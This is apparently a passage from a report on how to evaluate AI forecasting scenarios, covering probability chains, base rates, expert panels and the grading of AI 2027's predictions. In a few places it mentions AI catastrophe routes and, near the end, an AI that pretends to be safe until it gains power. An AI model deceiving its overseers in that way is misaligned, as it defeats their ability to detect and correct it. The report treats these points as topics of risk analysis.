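Harms also listed routes that the five stages leave out, such as people using an obedient AI to commit mass murder, or humanity gradually losing influence as it competes with AIs. The blogger had considered misuse separately and given it an 8% chance, about three times the 2.6% he gave his main chain. It was reasonable to leave misuse out of an estimate about misalignment, but the 2.6% therefore covers less than half of his estimate of the total danger from AI.

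### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiply the probabilities of ten steps and defend the method directly. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. They took the contest's definition of AGI to mean AI that is in use on a large scale by 2043 and can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour.

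| Step, given all earlier steps | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
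| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The second step is there because people take 20 to 30 years to learn a skilled job, mostly by trying things one after another. Faster computers don't speed this up much, since an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés in sequence any faster than a human chef can. Companies would need good simulations, or many copies of an AI that pool what they learn.

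The third step has the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 calculations per second. A leading chip of 2023 performed about 10^15 per second in practice and cost perhaps $2.50 an hour, so matching a brain would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. They expect hardware to become only 10 to 100 times as cost-effective. The rest of the saving has to come from AGI needing far less computation than a brain, and they are very unsure whether it will need so little.

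They admit that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they ask whether theirs is fair. On missing routes, they say the steps are general enough to cover nearly any kind of AGI. On conditioning, they say they did adjust the later steps. For example, they assume that chip factories and power plants go up much faster in a world close to AGI than they do today. They also assume a higher risk of war and strict regulation in that world, because governments would feel threatened. Success at one step can therefore make a later step less likely, so proper conditioning doesn't always raise the product.

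The defence on routes works only for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's strict definition of transformative AGI. That definition excludes both superhuman AI that costs too much to replace most workers and AI that does all office work but has no robots. Either could transform the world in the ordinary sense. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they expect stunning progress by 2043 and think transformative AGI is fairly likely by 2100. Quoting their 0.4% as the chance of powerful AI by 2043 therefore misrepresents their estimate.

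Reluctance to give extreme probabilities could still have lowered the result. Adding ten percentage points to every step, up to a maximum of 100%, raises the total nearly sixfold, from 0.4% to 2.3%. That is still far below the judges' range, so small errors can't account for the whole disagreement. A single large error can't either, since the total would be only 2.5% even if the third step were certain.

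AI progress up to late 2026 bears mostly on the first three steps. The paper's case for 60% on algorithms relied on the unreliability of GPT-4 and on slow progress in robot walking, self-driving cars and radiology. Since then, the length of software task that AI can complete has been doubling every few months. This is a reason to raise the first figure, but it is weaker evidence for the second, because a program can be tested much faster than a soufflé. As for cost, companies could hardly sell AI programming at $250,000 an hour, so at least some skilled work must need far less computation than the paper's estimate for a brain. Progress in software is little evidence about robots, and even less about wars or pandemics.

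A reader who now considers the first three steps certain would still get only about 10%, the product of the other seven. But she shouldn't keep those seven figures unchanged, because they depend on when the first three steps happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that the hardware for human-scale AI would arrive only shortly before 2043. If cheap AGI came in 2032 instead, there would be a decade to build robots and chip factories, and a two-year delay caused by a war would no longer matter. If she then gave robots 85%, chips and power 80%, and avoiding any delay past the deadline 60%, the product would be 41%. In a forecast with a deadline, a conditional probability should reflect how early the previous steps succeeded, but most staged estimates, including this one, include only whether they did.

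### Too many routes

The opposite error is to make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and overestimating the probability of each. With 20 independent routes at 5% each, the chance that at least one leads to the event is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If each route really has only a 0.5% chance, the total is less than 10%. The same reluctance to use extreme numbers can cause this error, since someone who thinks a route is far-fetched may write 5% to be safe. Support theory also predicts that listing routes separately will make the event seem more likely. This error is harder to notice than the multiple-stage fallacy because people seldom write the numbers down and instead just say that there are many ways the event could happen.

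Different routes to an outcome can also depend on the same condition. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) says there is "a disjunctive character" to the claim that AI capable of human-level science could quickly outperform people, because any one of its many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would suffice. That may be right, but only if each advantage is enough on its own. If slow laboratory experiments limit scientific progress, faster thinking and better mathematics may both fail for the same reason, and adding more advantages to the list wouldn't help much until somebody had dealt with the experiments.

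The caution about grouping outcomes in a storyline also applies to long lists of ways AI could fall short of being transformative. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe several futures with impressive AI that doesn't meet their definition, from self-driving tractors to AGI that is too expensive to use widely. These futures are worth imagining, but their number isn't evidence that success is unlikely, because a writer could just as easily divide success into twenty versions.

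### Which ending needs everything to go right?

In Carlsmith's account, an AI catastrophe happens only if six premises are all true. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues instead that survival has several requirements: researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisations that build AGI have to manage it well, and somebody has to find a way to use it that stops others from destroying the world. He thinks failure at any of these could be enough for ruin, which he considers more than 90% likely within our lifetimes.

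Soares anticipated the objection that he was committing the same fallacy in reverse, by multiplying several lowish chances of success. He agreed that the conditions are correlated, mainly through how competent humanity is. If people turn out to be good at solving one of these problems, they will probably be good at the others, so adding problems to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. He thinks that chance is small, citing the US government's early response to COVID-19. He also grants that a very good technical solution might make up for poor management or coordination, so not all of his conditions are strictly necessary, and he calls the list a toy model.

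Neither description is logically preferable. If catastrophe requires A, B and C, then survival requires only that one of them be false, and both statements describe the same possibilities. The form of the argument doesn't determine the probability either, and most of the disagreement is about the probabilities people assign. When Soares put his own numbers into the three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument, he got about 77% for catastrophe. An optimist could accept Soares's three conditions for survival, give each a 95% chance, and get 86% for survival.

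The two forms can also both be right at different levels. Suppose ten companies could each cause a catastrophe, but only if several things go wrong together at that company, which has a 5% chance of happening. If the companies' failures are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If they all use the same methods, which either work for everyone or for no one, it stays at 5%. Carlsmith's premises resemble the things that must go wrong at one company, while Soares's worry is closer to the risk across all ten.

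Evidence on how failures are related would therefore help more than further argument about form. Useful evidence would include whether a dangerous flaw in one company's AI also appears in its rivals' systems, whether a fix for one works for the others, and how people respond to near misses. Bentham's Bulldog gave a 60% chance that a near miss would lead people to shut dangerous AI down, while Soares thinks it wishful to expect a warning to wake people up, so each serious incident tests both views. It also matters whether developers foresee problems or only repair them afterwards. A company that fixed ten flaws only after they appeared has shown that it can recover from mistakes, but has given little reason to expect that it would prevent one that left no chance to recover.

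## Checking a storyline against past cases, forecasting panels and events

Multiplying the probabilities of a storyline's steps accounts only for the steps its writer thought of. A reader can also check the storyline against outside evidence: how often similar things have happened before, what other forecasters expect, and how its early claims have turned out.

### The outside view

In a 1993 paper, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished the inside view of a project, which starts from its plan and likely obstacles, from the outside view, which starts from the results of similar projects. Kahneman had once belonged to a team in Israel that was writing a school course on judgment and decision-making. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but the team took eight years. After they made their estimates, Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared.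 The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, which was as short as everyone else's.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their results, and decides where the new project belongs in it. In a study of 258 transport projects, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that costs exceeded the estimates by an average of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Under British government guidance based on this work, rail planners should add 40% to their estimate for a 50% chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance.

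He later collected data on more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. About 48% stayed within budget, 8.5% met both budget and deadline, and only 0.5% met both and delivered the promised benefits. A storyline in which a vast programme of new data centres or verification technology meets its budget, deadline and goals therefore describes an outcome that about one in 200 of these projects achieved.

### Base rates for a US–China agreement

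Plan A needs the United States and China to agree on AI in 2029, start inspecting each other's data centres within about a year, and keep the deal going until 2040. Its authors think this unlikely. An obvious reference class for how long such a deal would last is nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The two sides signed seven treaties that limited their nuclear arsenals or missile defences:

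| Treaty | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) | 1972 | 1972–2002 |
| SALT II | 1979 | Never |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) | 1987 | 1988–2019 |
| START I | 1991 | 1994–2009 |
| START II | 1993 | Never |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions | 2002 | 2003–2011 |
| New START | 2010 | 2011–2026 |

Four of the seven agreements, or 57%, stayed in force for the eleven years that Plan A needs. But the ABM treaty had no on-site inspections, and New START's inspections stopped in 2020, after nine years. Only the INF treaty and START I had more than eleven years of inspections, which lowers the rate to two in seven, or 29%.

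Both rates leave out proposals that never became treaties. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed international control of atomic energy with inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests failed in 1963 partly because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. No standard list of such failures exists, so it is much harder to estimate how often a proposal leads to a treaty than how long treaties last. Successful talks could be slow. The INF treaty took six years from the first negotiations and START I took nine. New START took only one, but its negotiators could reuse much of START I.

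Someone who expects governments to see AI as a common enemy may prefer wartime alliances as the reference class. Britain and the Soviet Union, long hostile to each other, signed an agreement three weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. The record of allies keeping their promises depends on how researchers count. Alan Sabrosky found in 1980 that states had honoured only 27% of the alliances that a war put to the test. Twenty years later, Brett Ashley Leeds and her colleagues checked what each treaty required and found that states kept their word about 75% of the time. Wartime alliances give less reason to expect inspections, though. The Americans and the British kept their atomic bomb project secret from their Soviet ally, which learned about it from spies.

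A forecaster who can't decide between the reference classes can weight them. Suppose she would give a verified deal by 2030 a 5% chance based on arms control and a 30% chance based on wartime alliances, and she finds arms control three times as convincing a guide. Her estimate is then 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 30%, or about 11%. She can use past cases to some extent to estimate the 5% and the 30%, but they are hardly any help in choosing the weights.

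Fast AI progress makes every reference class less reliable. The missiles of 1991 were much like those of 1982, so diplomats could spend nine years on a treaty about them. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026, it would double 27 times in nine years, growing more than a hundred-million-fold. Progress that fast would leave negotiators less time than they had for any of the arms control treaties, but it might also create the sense of emergency that made the alliance of 1941 possible. A forecaster who departs from the base rate for either reason should say by how much.

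### Will the US government lead the project?

A 2025 workshop combined reference classes with a panel of forecasters. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes how six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy spent three hours considering whether the US government would lead the first project to build an AI that makes AI research ten times as fast, assuming that project is American and succeeds by 2035. The government would count as leading only if it decided when to start and stop developing the system and also acquired the finished model, so the power to halt a company's training run would not be enough.

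The organisers gave the participants data on 35 American innovations, sorted into five classes. Governments led 23% of past AI developments, 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of technologies with military and civilian uses, 63% of ambitious science and engineering projects, and 78% of megaprojects. A forecaster who copied the rate from one class could have answered anywhere from 23% to 78%, depending on the class.

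The participants' median estimates averaged 34%, closer to the lower classes than to the 52% average of all five. They were doubtful partly because AI may move too fast for the government to react and partly because a tenfold speed-up in research would not grab attention. The main reason for higher estimates was competition with China. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. Discussion hardly changed anyone's estimate.

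The 34% is a conditional forecast. If such a system has a 60% chance of first appearing in the United States by 2035, the chance that a government-led project builds it by then is 0.6 × 34%, or about 20%. In *AI 2027* the government gains influence over the leading company's main decisions within two years. The workshop suggests that this step is plausible but can't be taken for granted, though it would be more likely under a looser definition of leadership.

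### LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make better forecasts, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel regularly questions AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its first survey, in 2025, described three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
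- **Moderate:** AI works as a collaborator on research, creative work and longer programming jobs.
- **Rapid:** AI writes prizewinning novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and beats any human software engineer.

FRI asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. In the version that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow, which leaves about 49% for moderate. FRI's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, first reported these shares as probabilities, and FRI corrected it after readers objected.

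The difference matters because a forecast of a vote share isn't a forecast of who wins. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She thinks that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it happened, and that 10% would choose it even if it didn't. The average share she should expect is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

But the most likely share, and also the median, is 10%. Her best answer is 26% if FRI scores her by squared error and 10% if it scores her by absolute error, and neither figure is her probability. On the same assumptions, an expected share of 23% would mean a probability of about 16%. Some experts may have ignored the complication and just given their probability, so nobody can be sure what the 23% measures.

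*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post, also objects that even the slow scenario includes a good deal of progress and that there is no option for stagnation. People who see the scenario labelled "slow" may take it to be the least that could happen. A LEAP co-author replied that the slow scenario was also the "best match" for anything slower, that other questions covered extreme outcomes better, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The reply explains how to interpret the answers, but the label may still have influenced them. FRI could measure any such effect by giving a second group a set of scenarios that starts with stagnation.

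Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used much the same scenarios in a separate survey between October 2025 and February 2026, but asked for probabilities that add up to 100%:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

These are still probabilities of what a panel of experts would judge the best match, so a little of the first problem remains. They suggest that a storyline with rapid progress by 2030 is a minority view but well within the range that informed people take seriously. The averages also don't show how much respondents disagreed. Among people who work on AI or AI policy, the middle half of the answers for slow progress ran from about 17% to 60%.

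The survey can also test a storyline's predictions about the effects of advanced AI. In Plan A, the US economy grows by about 50% in 2032. When Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume rapid progress, their median forecast was 3.3% annual growth for 2025–2029 and 3.5% for 2045–2049. For the later period, their median 90th percentile was 7%, while AI experts expected 5.3%, with a 90th percentile of 9.3%. Neither period includes 2032, and Plan A's AI may be more capable than the survey's. Even so, anyone who accepts the scenario's growth has to explain why nearly all of these people are wrong about the economy, not just the technology. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement over long-run growth and employment came from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy.

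### Correcting for a panel's own errors

A panel is a useful check only if its forecasts are reasonably good, and agreement among its members is weak evidence of that. LEAP's experts and superforecasters tend to forecast similar progress on most questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports deep disagreements about the reasons. Some forecasters attribute high company valuations and the rapid building of data centres to a bubble, while others expect better AI agents to raise companies' revenue sharply without extra staff.

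LEAP's panelists have come to expect more from AI. LEAP asked the same people in 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert expected AGI around 2050, on a demanding definition and assuming it arrives before 2100. By Carlsmith's consistency check, panelists who expect to keep raising their ratings should raise them now to the level they expect to reach.

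Forecasters don't always err in the same direction, so moving all of the panel's dates earlier would be too simple a correction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses another survey, which the research group AI Digest ran in 2025. Respondents expected AI to solve 88% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. They also predicted the leading AI companies' combined revenue, and their forecast was only about half the actual figure.

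### Early events that would change a forecast

Panels can also look for events that would show early on which storyline the world is following. FRI developed a method called conditional trees, in which interviewers ask experts which events in the next few years would most change their probability for a distant outcome. Other forecasters then estimate how likely each event is, and how likely the outcome would be if the event did or did not happen.

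Suppose a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance and is considering three possible events:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event | Chance of catastrophe if it happens | Chance if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 11% | 9% | 1 point |
| B | 20% | 30% | 5% | 8 points |
| C | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 1.6 points |

Event B is worth watching most closely. Event C would be by far the most alarming, but it is so unlikely that a forecaster would probably learn little by waiting for it. The average change in the last column is only one of several ways to measure how useful an event is to watch.

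In a trial published in 2024, FRI interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and used the interviews to write 75 questions about the risk of human extinction from AI. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. The factor of nine is very uncertain because there were only eight forecasters. The trial also measured how much people say they would change their minds, which may differ from how much they would.

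METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with FRI, used conditional forecasts to examine a step that *AI 2027* depends on. It asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Someone who gives this step a low probability can accept the scenario's early dates and still reject its intelligence explosion.

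### How AI 2027's first predictions turned out

Comparing a scenario with events is the most direct check, though at first it can test only the scenario's opening. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared 2025 with the scenario. For each numerical prediction, the group estimated how fast events were moving relative to the prediction, with 1 meaning exactly on schedule. The overall pace was about 0.65. Averaging the individual predictions gave 0.75, but the group preferred to average by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power.

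Some of the individual results were:

- AI solved 74.5% of SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% at publication. The scenario had 85%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- Its valuation was $500 billion in October, a level that the scenario's leading company reached in June.
- AI sped up research less than the scenario had it doing, mainly because the group now thought it had overestimated the speed-up at the start of the story.

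The grade depended heavily on the yardstick. The time horizon for coding tasks was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical *AI 2027* run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the group's published curve, which contained an error. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, reported a SWE-bench score of 80% for the same AI system instead of 74.5%, probably because the two scores come from different test setups. Measured from the starting point of 72%, a score of 80% is 62% of the predicted gain, while 74.5% is 19%.

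The group judged that most of the story's descriptions, such as impressive but unreliable AI agents, were on schedule. The story overstated the leading American company's lead over its rivals, which was at most about two months, not three to nine. These grades are encouraging, but the group graded its own predictions, had written them only months before the events, and admitted that some were already true at publication.

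To turn the pace into a forecast, the group stretched the calendar. The story's intelligence explosion runs through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65,

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

which moves it to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group's model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030. This assumes that the story has the right shape and only the wrong speed. Elections, for instance, don't move when AI is late. A crisis that the scenario sets in 2027 could now fall after January 2029, when the United States will have a new president.

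In August 2026 the group revised the pace upwards, to roughly 0.7–0.9. Part of the change may come from dropping older predictions, including the slow benchmark results of mid-2025, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. The scenario's political predictions were doing worse. In the scenario, the Chinese government combines the country's AI research into one top-priority project by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. A reader could therefore accept something close to the scenario's technological timeline while doubting its account of a race between two national projects.

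### What 2026 looks like, and other old storylines

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* is a harder test because he wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that someone who didn't know the date might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so his verdict isn't independent. *AI 2027* credits the older story with predicting American limits on chip exports, training runs that cost $100 million, and AIs that reason step by step before answering, but says it also got many things wrong.

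Kokotajlo underestimated some developments and overestimated others. His story had AI playing the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but in November 2022 Meta announced a system that had already ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories, which has happened much less than in the story.

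The success of the 2021 story is good evidence that Kokotajlo is an unusually capable forecaster, though selection weakens that evidence somewhat. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers remember this piece because it did well. With that many storylines, the best one would match events on several points even if none of the writers had any skill. A fairer test would be to choose a set of storylines before anyone knows how they turn out, then grade them all.

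*Situational Awareness* (2026) grades a different AI storyline, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was that freely available AI models would fade, and its failure also weakens the essay's argument about competition between countries. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the criteria later.

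### Scoring the claims instead of the path

If a forecaster gives a storyline a 5% chance and it doesn't come true, that result only slightly favours a rival who gave it 1%, by a ratio of 0.99 to 0.95. To learn more, a grader has to break the storyline into claims that someone can judge true or false, and the forecaster has to give each one a probability.

The Brier score is a simple way to grade such probabilities. It is (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a forecaster really believes that a claim has a probability of q but reports p, her expected score is

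q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

This is lowest when p = q, so she has no reason to exaggerate or hedge. Counting hits and misses doesn't have this advantage, because a claim made with 55% confidence counts the same as one made with 95%.

Take an invented storyline with two claims about technology and two about politics:

| Claim | Forecast | Came true? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
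| AI completes week-long programming tasks | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| A company earns $50 billion a year from AI | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| China merges its AI projects | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Washington and Beijing sign an AI treaty | 80% | No | 0.64 |

The average is 0.345, worse than saying 50% every time. But the technology claims average a good 0.125, while the political ones average a very poor 0.565. Scoring the two groups separately gives readers reason to trust this forecaster on technology but not on politics, although with so few claims, luck could explain much of the difference. Claims that share a cause, such as *AI 2027*'s seven predictions about computing power, also provide less evidence than their number suggests.

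A forecast of when a milestone will arrive needs several claims, such as the chance that it arrives by the end of 2027, 2029 and 2032. The rough curve for Lifland's superhuman coder forecast gives a 28% chance by the end of 2027. If none exists by then, his Brier score is 0.08 (lower is better), while someone who was 80% sure scores 0.64. Grading him on the title of *AI 2027* would treat the two forecasts as equally wrong.

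Some claims can't be graded in time. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. A good score on revenue and benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about whether the AIs would turn against people, which is the most important claim in the story. Most of Plan A's predictions apply only if the governments make the deal, so if there is no deal, the grader should leave those predictions out of the score.

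## Tests for calling a storyline the baseline

Events take years to confirm or refute a storyline, but readers have to decide much sooner whether to treat it as the baseline. Many scenario planners think nobody should call any single storyline the baseline.

### The dispute over naming a baseline

Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Shell, made the best-known case against favouring one scenario in two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles. He thought forecasts were dangerous because they are usually right while the world stays much the same, so managers learn to rely on them, but they fail during big changes, when they matter most. He also warned against writing three scenarios that differ only in degree, because managers tend to adopt the middle one as the baseline.

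In the early 1970s most of Shell's managers expected oil supplies to keep growing smoothly at low prices. Wack's team worked out what would have to happen for this to come true, and concluded that it would take three miracles at once. Companies would have to find enormous new reserves, exporting countries would have to pump as much as their customers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supplies, because there would be almost no spare capacity. In October 1973 Arab exporters cut supplies, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. Wack believed the exercise helped Shell react faster than its rivals. One success described by a participant is weak evidence for scenario planning in general, but the example shows how easily people can leave a baseline unexamined when they all share it.

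Paul Schoemaker, in a 1995 article on scenario planning, recommended writing several scenarios to counter overconfidence and tunnel vision. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND study what they call deep uncertainty, where people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how to value the results. They test a plan in thousands of simulated futures and look for the ones in which it fails, instead of asking which future is most likely. Sarma and colleagues apply a similar idea to AGI. They advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and warn against basing plans on comfortable futures that merely seem probable.

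Forecasters reply that readers will assign probabilities anyway. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without saying how likely any of them was. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that users would have to guess the probabilities, although they knew less than the experts. Two members of the scenario team, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, answered that emissions depend on human choices, which don't have probabilities of the kind that natural scientists use. The later history of RCP8.5 supports Schneider, because other researchers soon treated it as the expected future even though its designers didn't call it likely.

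Even a plan designed for many futures usually depends on a rough probability. Suppose a ministry is choosing between two plans. One costs nothing if AI advances slowly and $100 million if it advances fast, while the other costs $20 million either way. The first plan is cheaper on average only if fast progress has less than a 20% chance. The ministry needs to know whether the chance is above or below 20%, but it doesn't need an exact figure or a favourite story. Scenario writers who have studied the subject for a year can usually judge this better than their readers. They can answer much of the planners' objection by publishing several storylines with a rough probability for each.

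### Six tests

An author who still wants to call one storyline the baseline can use these six tests to check whether the name fits. They aren't an established standard. Some adapt published ideas, and others follow from research on prediction and from how probabilities combine across a chain of events.

The author should first say what "baseline" means: a central expectation, the most likely path, a path with no new policy, or a planning case, because different evidence counts against each one. Hausfather and Peters similarly wanted climate researchers to label RCP8.5 as an unlikely worst case. Readers can check for consistency by replacing "baseline" with each of the four terms wherever it appears. If different terms fit different passages, the author has changed the meaning.

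The next test is the storyline's percentile on each quantity that matters, such as the date of AGI or the rate of economic growth. Scott Alexander called *AI 2027* an 80th percentile fast scenario, and one of his co-authors suggested a range from the 15th to the 85th percentile for a story based on the mode. A central expectation should be near the 50th. Checking several quantities together is important because a story at the 20th percentile on each of five quantities can be far more extreme overall, unless the five are strongly correlated.

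The reader can then count the surprises and note whether each one helps or hinders the story's ending. Harms and Lifland both thought *AI 2027* had too few surprises. The check on direction is this report's addition. If surprises were independent and equally likely to help or hinder, six would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. A story in which all six do has probably left out some that would have gone the other way.

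To see how much a storyline's ending depends on luck, a reader can replace each favourable step, one at a time, with its most likely failure. A step is favourable if it helps bring about the ending, even if the ending is a disaster. The most likely failure is usually something ordinary, such as a two-year delay, which is harder to dismiss than a war. Wack's list of miracles is similar, but he asked what had to go right rather than what would follow if it went wrong.

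Any detailed path is improbable, so the author should also estimate the probability of the whole family of similar storylines. No source proposes this as a test for baselines. The author must first define the family by a few important variables. The scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, for example, differ mainly in whether automated research speeds up progress and whether one developer dominates. The author should also compare families of similar breadth, since defining a family more loosely makes it more probable.

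Finally, the author asks whether someone with the opposite hopes would accept the label. This test has no published source either, but one reason to use it is that wishful thinking seems to have affected the predictions of the students who wrote about their tax returns. The other person doesn't have to like the storyline, only to agree that the label fits. In 2025, Republican senators who wanted to extend the 2017 tax cuts used a baseline in which the cuts continued, so extending them appeared to cost nothing. Democrats, who opposed the bill, rejected that baseline.

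### AI as normal technology

Two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a very different account of what to expect, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI may matter as much as electricity but will take decades to transform the economy. They say they want to describe "the median outcome", which is a claim about probability, but they give no probabilities because they think forecasters have neither a useful reference class nor a precise model for AI risk.

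The main assumption of *AI as Normal Technology* is that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies to spread the same way, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to become much more productive, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. In his slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives language models, AI code editors and people making simple apps as examples of the first three stages.

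Safety is one limit on how quickly AI can be put to use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can injure or kill people. A widely sold tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. People's habits are another limit. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

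Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They don't expect AI to become much more capable than people who use AI, except at a few tasks such as chess, where speed is decisive. They predict, for example, that it won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

"AI as Normal Technology" also assumes that people will stay in control. It expects companies to avoid AI that makes too many mistakes because it would lose them money, regulators to fill the gaps, and more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. It concedes that neither markets nor regulators have done this well for social media. The paper calls catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks it discusses. It argues that an AI would have to prove itself on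 minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones, so one that took its orders too literally would fail early. An AI might instead pretend to be safe until it had power, but the paper regards this as an engineering problem that other AI systems can help to solve.

The essay leaves out military AI and what comes after the world it describes, so it can't show how the United States and China would behave in an arms race, which is central to *AI 2027*.

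In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later called their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". When Kokotajlo's group asked what they thought the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. They offered no scenarios for 2035 or 2045, because they think human choices could still lead to very different futures. They also described their framework as a default for comparing more dramatic accounts. They expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly, so they don't think a disappointing model or a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. Adoption figures are a better test of it. The guide reports, for instance, that the share of American doctors who consulted AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

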